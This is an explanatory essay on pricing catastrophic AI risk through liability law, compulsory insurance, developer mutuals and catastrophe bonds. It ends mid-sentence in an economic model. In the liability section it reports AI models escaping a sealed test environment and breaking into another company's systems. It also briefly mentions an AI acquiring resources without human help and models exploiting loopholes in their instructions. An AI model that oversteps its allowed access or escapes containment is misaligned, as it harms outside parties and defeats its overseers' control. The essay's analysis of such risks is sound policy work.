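# Insurance and catastrophe bonds as ways to price catastrophic AI risk

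## Why the largest AI risks are mostly uninsured

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may cause accidents that cost far more than they could pay. Since about 2024, several legal scholars and insurance specialists have been working out how to charge them for that risk in advance. The central figure is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, has built on Weil's scheme and disputed parts of it. The proposals include compulsory liability insurance, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens) and punitive damages (which a court adds to ordinary compensation) for incidents that came close to catastrophe. Under each proposal, a developer could lower its costs by lowering the danger. The case for them starts from a gap in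 liability law that the insurance market currently does little to fill.

### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

An AI accident can hurt people who never dealt with the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by September, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. The developer keeps the revenue from the model while outsiders bear part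 of the harm, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Bystanders can't take their business elsewhere as unhappy customers can, so their only recourse is to sue.

Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, under one of two main rules. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant took too little care. In the textbook version, the defendant should have kept adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it would prevent. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice mostly compare a defendant's conduct with the best practice of its industry, so they require less care in an industry with low standards. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. This gives a developer a reason to do more safety research than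 its rivals and to hold back a model it cannot make safe. Economists can prove that, with full information and well-functioning courts, liability leads firms to the efficient level of care, where one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of harm.

That proof applies only if the defendant can pay. For illustration, suppose a firm has $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion × 1/1,000, or $1 billion a year. A court can take no more than the firm has, so the firm's expected payment is at most $50 billion × 1/1,000, or $50 million a year, which is 5% of the expected harm. Suppose a safety measure costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million a year, but the firm's expected damages by only $25 million. A firm that looked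 only at its liabilities would reject the measure. It would do the same under a negligence rule, even if adopting the measure counted as due care and freed it from all liability, because it would be spending $100 million a year to avoid an expected payment of $50 million.

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the effect in real companies. How well the idea applies to AI developers depends on the size of the accident. Trout used figures from mid-2025 to assess which developers could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could clearly pay. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising new money, if investors were still willing to fund them. Trout concluded, to his surprise,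 that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with developers' incentives at this scale. He gave more weight to the race for market share and to overconfident founders, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

He may well be right about $20 billion. But he chose that sum because he thinks it is about the most commercial insurers could cover, and we can infer little from it about larger losses. A loss of $1 trillion exceeds the net assets of every company on his list.

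### What insurers do, and which risks they avoid

Insurance could close part of the gap, because an insurer collects the cost of a possible disaster in yearly instalments. The premium starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim times its size. The insurer adds a margin for running costs, the capital it must hold in reserve and its uncertainty about the probability. If the premium falls when a developer takes more care, the developer has a reason to guard even against an accident that would bankrupt it.

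Insurance also weakens the policyholder's reason to take care, since somebody else now bears the loss. Insurers call this moral hazard and limit it in several ways. A deductible leaves the first part of every loss with the policyholder. Inspections let the insurer base the premium on what it finds. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, visits the plants regularly and adjusts each premium to the results. An insurer can also require particular safety practices as a condition of cover, reject a claim when the policyholder has broken the terms, or refuse to sell a policy. Most of these methods work only if the insurer can observe its customer. Trout describes an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer.

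Insurers buy reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to other companies with a wider spread of business. This works as long as losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than twenty. If every policyholder runs the same AI model and one defect triggers all the claims together, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer loses nothing in most years and $10 billion in roughly one year in a hundred. A reinsurer that covers part of the losses of fifty such insurers is no safer if all their customers depend on that model.

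AI is close to this second case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint by insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, says that over 80% of deployments rely on just three model providers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers usually judge whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern the loss: whether it strikes at random, how large it could be at most, how large it is on average, how often it happens, and how much more the customer knows about it than the insurer. The others are an adequate premium, acceptable limits on cover, consistency with public policy, and legality. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think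 tank, applied the criteria to generative AI and found that it met one and failed three, with the other five in doubt.

Allen discusses the failures under maximum loss, average loss and unequal information, although his summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. On average loss, he notes that AI has cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, the engineering firm Arup $25 million and Anthropic $1.5 billion. The range is wide, but these losses came from a chatbot's wrong answer, a deepfake fraud and a copyright settlement. An insurer could price them as separate risks, much as it does fire and theft.

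*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condensed Berliner's list into six tests of insurability and applied them to individual dangers. Hallucination, where a model presents invented claims as fact, passed all six. The breakdown of a widely used model failed three: the losses are not independent, their total has no clear upper bound, and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than any customer would pay. The obstacle for insurers is that losses accumulate across their customers, which would remain a problem even if each single loss were easy to price.

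### Three layers of loss

Losses fall into three layers, depending on who could pay for them. Insurers can cover the lowest layer from premiums and reserves, either alone or by sharing a policy. The middle layer needs a larger pool of capital, which might come from investors in catastrophe bonds, an industry-wide fund, or the state. The top layer is non-compensable harm, for which nobody could collect an award, either because the sum is too large or because no working court would remain. Human extinction is the extreme case. Charging a developer for risks in this layer could still deter it, but could not compensate the victims.

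Estimates of where the lowest layer ends range from $500 million to $20 billion, mainly because they measure different things. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a figure of about $10 billion for the largest insurance policies. Trout puts the largest single policies, those for airlines and nuclear operators, in the low billions. A company that holds several of them may have total coverage in the low tens of billions, and he takes $20 billion as the limit of what commercial insurers can cover.

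For decades, insurers have known the risks that both authors describe. For catastrophic risk from frontier AI, Trout's estimate is far lower. He expects that a few specialist insurers might cover a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the sum insured, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects too few willing sellers for a market to work much above $500 million. He bases that figure on conversations with insurers, not on published quotes, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

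Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about insuring the ordinary business use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They think insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they pool their data and agree on standards. They don't expect the same for biological or nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over an AI system, and would leave those risks to specially built institutions and government backstops.

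These ceilings matter for the imaginary firm with $50 billion. If the insurer priced the risk correctly, a $20 billion policy on top of the firm's assets would raise the share of expected harm it pays for from 5% to 7%. A $500 million policy would raise it to only 5.05%. Insurers couldn't simply write a bigger policy, because the firm's disaster would use up nearly all of the roughly $1.1 trillion of surplus that all property and casualty insurers in the United States hold together. That surplus also has to back their coverage of every fire, storm and car crash.

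### The market in late 2026

Most businesses that use AI rely on insurance policies that were not written for it. General liability policies cover injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, and errors-and-omissions policies cover faulty professional or technical work. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, insurers call the coverage "silent cover". The policy may pay, depending on how a court reads the wording, but the premium doesn't account for the risk. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover.

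Insurers have responded largely by excluding AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions this year and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. W. R. Berkley's exclusion, one of the broadest, bars any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could void the cover. Some insurers want only the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, secured the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

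By September, ISO's standard generative AI exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, and ISO was already drafting another for AI agents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions have since been spreading through errors-and-omissions policies as well, and that most clients don't know about them. John Doyle, who runs the large broker Marsh, has warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

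Meanwhile, a small market for explicit AI cover has emerged. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Only 461 of the 1,430 combinations had any visible position. Of those, 52.7% were claims of cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. Hallucination, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive data were among the best covered threats. No product covered losses that one model's failure could cause across many insurers' customers.

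The Geneva Association's table from October 2025 looks much bleaker. It lists 14 kinds of AI risk across eight ordinary lines of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted, since 14 of Leung and colleagues' 26 products were designed or amended to cover AI. Leung and colleagues also accepted the claims in insurers' marketing, and they call their share of claimed cover an upper bound. Neither study measures the dollar amount of cover, and the specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

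Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. The evidence so far supports them on hallucinations and data leaks, but it is much weaker for coverage of the developers themselves. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size, $1.5 billion, from its own funds. Developers also shift losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. This cap doesn't apply to claims from third parties, who haven't signed the contract.

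The new exclusions hardly matter for the worst accidents, because older ones already apply. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These categories include several of the disasters that AI experts fear most. Low limits on each claim reduce whatever coverage remains. Firms also have little reason to insure against losses large enough to bankrupt them, because they would never have to pay those losses in full. For this reason, Trout and Weil both want the law to require developers to buy insurance.

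## Compulsory liability insurance and whether insurers can price the risk

An insurance mandate for AI developers would work much like the one for drivers. The law would set a minimum amount of cover, and a developer that could not find an insurer to provide it would have to change its plans or stop. In his 2024 article on tort law, Weil proposed that the minimum rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon would need more cover than one whose model could not.

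Weil described the insurer's role in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Before selling a policy, the insurer uses its own specialists or an outside firm to evaluate the developer from what it can observe: how much computing power went into training, how the models did on tests of capability and safety, and how widely the developer has released them. The insurer charges more when it has less evidence, so a developer can lower its premium by making its systems easier to inspect. The insurer's money is at risk while the policy runs, so the insurer has a reason to keep checking that the developer meets the policy's safety conditions, and to refuse further cover until the developer fixes a fault.

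Commercial liability policies last only a year and cover a whole company, whatever it sells. Weil makes this point in reply to sceptics who say nobody can write a lasting policy on a technology that changes every few months. Ordinary model updates would fall under the existing policy. The insurer would re-evaluate the developer and reprice its policy in response to a new frontier training run, capabilities beyond those the insurer had tested, or a decision to publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy.

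### Insurers or auditors

The leading proposals for private oversight give this job to auditors instead. The state would license private verifiers, and each developer would hire one to check its safety work. Weil objects that a verifier that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters answer that the state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. But the state would need technical expertise to check the verifiers' judgments, and the proposals use private verifiers because the state lacks that expertise.

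Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history supports his side. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and needed reliable tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and the system still works because a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on bystanders, so customers won't push developers to choose a strict verifier.

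Insurers have a better incentive than auditors to judge risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. But competition can distort this incentive. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes underprice on purpose to win customers and collect data on losses. If serious claims are rare, an insurer can do this for years before it learns what the risk costs.

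Congress is currently considering a bill that would require audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it would require yearly independent audits of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest by licensed verifiers. The verifiers would also face conflict-of-interest rules, according to a PolicyRisk summary. Those rules could meet part of Weil's objection, although the developer would still hire its own verifier. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress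 ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

California's SB 813 would have protected developers from tort suits if they met a private body's standards, but it failed this year. Connecticut passed a milder law in the spring, creating a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Weil thinks Congress could shift from auditors to insurers with a single amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

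### Why the mandate needs liability behind it

A liability policy pays out when the policyholder owes somebody damages. If a statute shields developers, or if victims can't prove their case, the insurer has few claims to pay and the premium falls, even though the danger stays the same. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, after the group suggested that insurance alone could make developers bear the costs they impose on others.

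The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill that would create this liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Institute argues that victims could hardly prove negligence or a defect, because the developers hold the evidence. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it. Yearly insurance policies fit that provision poorly, because the developer can't recall the weights and the insurer can't monitor everyone who runs them. The bill's key provisions also don't require developers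 to carry insurance, so a developer facing a trillion-dollar claim would still be unable to pay it.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, doubts that strict liability would help the people it is meant to protect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he notes that most accident victims already have their own insurance, such as health cover. When a company's liability insurer pays for the same injury, two policies cover one loss, and the company recovers the cost of its policy through higher prices. Strict liability would multiply these duplicate payments. Even if it made products safer, people would be worse off if the extra safety was worth less to them than the extra insurance cost.

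This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, where the victims are often customers who pay the higher prices. It is weaker against the Institute's bill, which applies only to catastrophes. A hospital patient who dies because an AI system disabled the power grid may never have bought anything from the developer, and health insurance does not cover damage to the grid.

### Two mandates

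Trout argues that a mandate could have a large effect or almost none, depending on its details. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would presumably gain from a larger market for AI insurance. He did the research before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it.

Trout first considers a broad, shallow mandate, under which many developers and many businesses that use their models must carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers may write exclusions, and a company may buy its policy from an insurer it owns. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, put modest effort into modelling the risk, and learn the right price from claims. They would exclude biological attacks and infrastructure failures wherever they legally could. Google and Microsoft would use their in-house insurers, which would keep the risk within the same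 corporate group and provide no independent check. Trout concludes that this mandate would do little, if anything, to reduce harm. If the Future of Life Institute's bill also became law, a $100 million policy would cover at most a tenth of the smallest property loss that triggers strict liability.

Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to catastrophes named in the law, such as biological and nuclear harm or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need around $2 billion of cover or more. Insurers could not exclude the named catastrophes and would need a high financial strength rating, and developers could not use in-house insurers.

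Existing insurers would probably not sell a $2 billion policy. At the 6 to 10% rates that Trout's contacts mentioned for smaller policies, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford a high premium. Weil accepts that a developer may have to slow down if it can't afford the premium for the risk it creates. But Trout worries that no insurer will offer a policy at a sensible price, and says that halting AI development for that reason would be a "pyrrhic victory".

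The shortage also makes his design work, because developers that can neither buy the cover nor provide it themselves have a strong reason to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they fail to agree on one, the government could force insurance companies into a joint pool that must offer the cover. In the American nuclear power industry, a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers some risks, and a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers others.

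Trout prefers the mutual. It returns its surplus to its members, so it costs them less, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. It would also have reason to fund safety research, because an insurer that covers every developer gains whenever any of them uses a safety discovery, whereas a developer that makes one bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. Antitrust law might restrict such close cooperation, but Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act already exempts insurers from much of that law, provided that the mutual doesn't arbitrarily exclude a developer.

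A mutual with half a dozen members would spread risk badly, and Trout accepts that pooling does little for rare, enormous losses. He values the mutual mainly as a supervisor of its members. But its owners would be the same companies whose overconfidence he blames for underinvestment in safety, and all of them would want low premiums. His safeguard is that no single member would control the board, which protects better against one reckless developer than against an error the whole industry shares.

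In September 2026, Trout returned to the idea with AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that courts are slow and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual they propose would enforce safety standards, have its members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. According to a 2025 proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs, developers might form a mutual without being told to if the law made them share liability for each other's disasters. Many of the largest American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete fiercely.

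### The lesson of cyber insurance

All of these designs require someone to work out a sensible premium. Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that anyone can. They made their case in an August 2025 paper and summarised it in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, hoping insurers would find out which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but insurers mostly did not give the discounts. They usually set a company's premium by its revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

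Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this failure partly to a lack of data, because companies hid most attacks, and partly to attackers changing their methods. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which can establish that a company uses encryption but not that it uses it properly. Closer inspections would have cost money and driven customers to less demanding competitors. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept the details of an attack out of the record in case a plaintiff obtained them, which protected the policyholder in court but lost evidence about which defences had failed. They expect AI to be harder still, because experts don't agree on what makes a model safe, and they would start with laws that require companies to report incidents and test their systems.

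Trout agrees about much of this history, but thinks that cyber insurers have begun to learn. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and the industry has settled on a few required defences, such as a second login step. An insurer can also attack an AI model to see how it fails, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. Even a crude premium that gave no credit for careful work would rise with the size of the business, which would discourage a developer from deploying its models too fast and too widely.

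If its premium were based on size, the imaginary firm from the previous section would get no discount for a $100 million safety measure that halved its chance of disaster. It could lower its premium only by doing less business. The insurer could still make the measure a condition of cover, but it would have to know which measure to require, and Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence suggests that insurers often don't know this.

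### What insurers got right and wrong

Trout also looked at how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe, and his most striking result concerns nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's 1975 estimate was one in 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

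The insurers deserve some credit for this, but perhaps less than Trout gives them. Premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so inferring insurers' risk estimates from them makes insurers look more pessimistic than they were, and in this case pessimism happened to be right. The study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may have influenced the premiums.

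Trout assesses cyber insurance by its loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers generally aim for 40 to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. It stayed low partly because other insurers paid some of the cost. The drug company Merck, for instance, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies.

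Loss ratios then jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and says insurers failed to foresee the lockdowns. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers failed to foresee ransomware, and that the surge in claims began in 2019, before any lockdown. Ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. This fits Trout's explanation, but it could also have happened because insurers corrected their prices and demanded better defences.

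The pandemic also surprised other insurers. Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and coped fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some that believed their policies excluded pandemics learned in court that they did not. Insurers were even less prepared for terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

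Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well when they know they are covering it, even with little data, but fail badly when they never thought of it. This supports his wish to name the catastrophes in the law. But insurers' successes came in markets where they had limited their possible losses. Nuclear and cyber policies both cap the payout, as Trout points out, and cyber policies often exclude the worst events. Adjusted for inflation, American Nuclear Insurers has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957. These successes are therefore weak evidence of whether insurers can price a whole catastrophe. They do suggest that insurers can estimate how often a serious accident will happen, which they need to know even for a capped policy.

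### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers could also practise estimating the size of a loss. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors propose an exercise like the one the US Treasury runs in its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. In this year's scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the length of the cloud outage. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the modelled losses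 exceeded $240 billion.

Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to do the same for AI disasters. They admit that these disasters could trigger one another and spread across the world, which would make them much harder to model than a plane crash. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of many of the resulting kinds of harm, such as a pandemic or a blackout. The exercise would make it harder for insurers to overlook a danger as they did before 2001. However, they would be estimating only what a disaster would cost. A premium also depends on how likely the disaster is, and there is no long record of frontier AI accidents from which to estimate that.

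Even with better estimates, insurers would cover losses only up to the policy's cap. Weil hopes mandatory insurance would still reduce the most extreme risks, because many precautions guard against both small and large accidents. The July breach of Hugging Face, for example, involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, so an insurer worried about another such breach would press for stronger safeguards and containment. But this helps only with precautions that pay for themselves by preventing ordinary losses.

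Weil concedes that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. An insurer facing a loss far beyond its capital is as judgment-proof as the developer, and has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The imaginary firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Under a $2 billion policy, this adds only $2 million a year to the insurer's expected claims, and would add the same amount if the disaster caused $10 trillion of harm. The safety measure that halves the risk would save the insurer $1 million a year and cost the developer $100 million. Under a $20 billion policy, the insurer would still save only $10 million a year. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose how they assess these risks, hold them liable for false assessments, and have public regulators continue to monitor the risks that the premium doesn't reflect.

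## Catastrophe bonds, industry pools and state backstops

Insurers reached the limits of their own capital long before AI, when they covered hurricanes and earthquakes. Reinsurers hold about $750 billion in total, according to the National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025), and a single worst-case hurricane might cost that much. Pension funds and other institutional investors manage about $80 trillion, and since the 1990s insurers have used catastrophe bonds to pass some of their largest risks to them. Sponsors issued $16.1 billion of these bonds between January and early June 2026 (Evans, *Total catastrophe bond issuance hits $16.1bn YTD in 2026*). Catastrophe bonds might also pay for the middle layer of AI losses, which is too large for insurers alone.

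### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $200 million of protection against a hurricane. As the bond's sponsor, it sets up a special purpose company solely for this deal. Investors pay the company $200 million for bonds that typically run for about three years, and the company holds the money as collateral in safe assets such as Treasury bills. Each year the insurer pays the investors a coupon, which serves as the premium, and they also receive the interest on the collateral. An 8% coupon would cost the insurer $16 million a year.

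If no qualifying hurricane strikes, the investors get their $200 million back at the end. If one does, the company hands some or all of the collateral to the insurer, which uses it to pay claims. The contract's trigger defines which hurricanes qualify. It may require the insurer's losses to pass a set amount, or wind speeds to reach a set level. An earthquake bond can use magnitude and location as its trigger.

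A catastrophe bond's collateral is still there if the sponsor goes bankrupt, which makes the bond attractive for a judgment-proof developer. But full collateral is expensive because every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of investors' money, whereas an insurer can back many policies with the same dollar because they rarely all pay at once.

The price depends first on the expected loss. In late 2025 Beazley, a British insurer, sold a bond against large cyberattacks. According to Artemis, a news service for this market, the safest notes would start to pay out once Beazley's losses passed $1 billion. The chance of that was 0.98% a year, but the expected loss was 0.82% because some attacks would use up only part of the money. The Royal Gazette reported that Beazley paid a 7% coupon on these notes, more than eight times the expected loss. On the riskiest notes, Artemis put the expected loss at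 2.05% and the coupon at 10.5%, about five times the expected loss. The gap between the coupon and the expected loss compensates investors for tying up their money and for the chance that the estimates are wrong.

### A bond for AI developers

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that a frontier AI developer, rather than an insurer, sponsor the bond and pay the coupon. If the developer's model caused a defined catastrophe, the collateral would go towards the damage. Developers might want this protection against lawsuits, or a regulator could make it a condition of a licence. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk and would presumably benefit from such a market.

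Because investors bear the loss, a bond with a fixed coupon would give the developer no extra reason to take care. Reti and Weil therefore propose a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, a public score of each developer's safety practices. The index would work like a credit rating, so safer developers would pay less. Developers would have to disclose measures of their risk and allow outside audits. Organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute already test models for dangerous abilities, and an industry body could combine their results into one score.

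To estimate the coupon, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year. This is their own guess, and they don't derive it from a model of AI accidents. They then add a "risk multiple" of four to six times the expected loss:

- 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
- 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

The total is five to seven times the expected loss, so Beazley's riskiest notes are at the low end of this range. Reti and Weil think five large developers might each be willing to pay about $10 million a year. That combined $50 million would support about $350 million of cover at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. With regulatory mandates and more confident investors, they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

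These sums are too small to change much about how developers behave. Reti and Weil don't say how far the index would move the coupon. If it moved the coupon across their whole range, from 14% to 10%, a developer whose share of the cover was $70 million to $100 million would save about $3 million to $4 million a year by going from the worst score to the best. The imaginary firm from the earlier sections could halve its risk with a safety measure that costs $100 million a year. Even if its coupon also halved, it would save only about $5 million a year. In a $5 billion market, each developer would have $1 billion of cover, and halving the coupon would save it $50 million to $70 million a year. That is still less than the measure costs, but a developer would notice it. A developer with a poor public score might also lose customers or investors, which these figures don't include.

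The cover is also small compared with the possible damage. The five developers would share at most $500 million, a quarter of what Trout's mandate would require from each of them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimated cost of $16 trillion to the United States from COVID-19. After a disaster of that size, the bonds would pay about three cents for every $1,000 of damage.

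### Choosing the trigger

Weather station data can settle whether a hurricane triggers a catastrophe bond's payout. No equivalent measure exists for AI. Reti and Weil consider three possible triggers: a court award, a measured event, and combined losses across the industry.

A court award is the most accurate trigger, since a court has decided who caused the harm and what it cost. It also ties each developer's coupon to its own conduct. But a lawsuit can easily outlast a three-year bond. Investors would have to leave their money in the company for years or take it back before the victims had won. The bond would also pay nothing if the law didn't make the developer liable, a weakness Weil and Arnold found in insurance.

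A bond triggered by a measured event could pay out within weeks. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system that gains access to resources above some threshold without human help. It is difficult to find an event that reliably accompanies catastrophe. One reader of their article asked how the trigger would apply if the resources were in an account under the name of a human working for the AI, or if a person used AI to obtain a biological weapon and then released it. A developer would also have a financial reason to prevent the events that trigger payment, and much less reason to worry about anything else.

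The World Bank's pandemic bonds tested this kind of trigger. The Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Payment depended on the number of deaths, the growth of the outbreak and its spread across borders. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. COVID-19 met the conditions, but the bonds and some related contracts did not release the money, about $196 million, until April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world. These problems arose even though the conditions were precise and used data that health authorities already collected. AI accidents have no agreed equivalent of a death count from a known virus.

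The industry-wide trigger would release money once total AI losses across all companies passed a set amount. Nobody would need to prove which developer's model was at fault, which would help if several models had acted together. Someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, and adding them up would take time. The main drawback is that each developer would have less incentive to be careful. If five equal developers shared one bond, a careless one would pay only a fifth of the increase in the coupon that its carelessness caused. Reti and Weil hope the safety index would correct some of this.

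They expect early bonds to mix these methods. A measured event might move the collateral into escrow, where it would stay until a court confirmed liability. This would prevent investors from withdrawing the collateral before the verdict, but it would not shorten victims' wait for payment.

### Letting developers write the terms

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose "AI risk bonds" for which each developer would choose its own trigger. They intend the bonds to cover misbehaviour by present systems, such as a model that exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps inventing facts where accuracy matters. They argue that no regulator could list every such failure in advance, and that any fixed list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would use the ratings to decide what yield to demand. If the trigger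 were met, the money would go directly to the victims.

They support the proposal with a small economic model. An investor has one unit of money and can buy a safe asset, which returns r, or the bond. The bond returns R if nothing happens and zero if the trigger is met. The investor values wealth w at u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), where a higher a means a stronger dislike of risk. Investors move their money until the two choices are equally attractive, which requires

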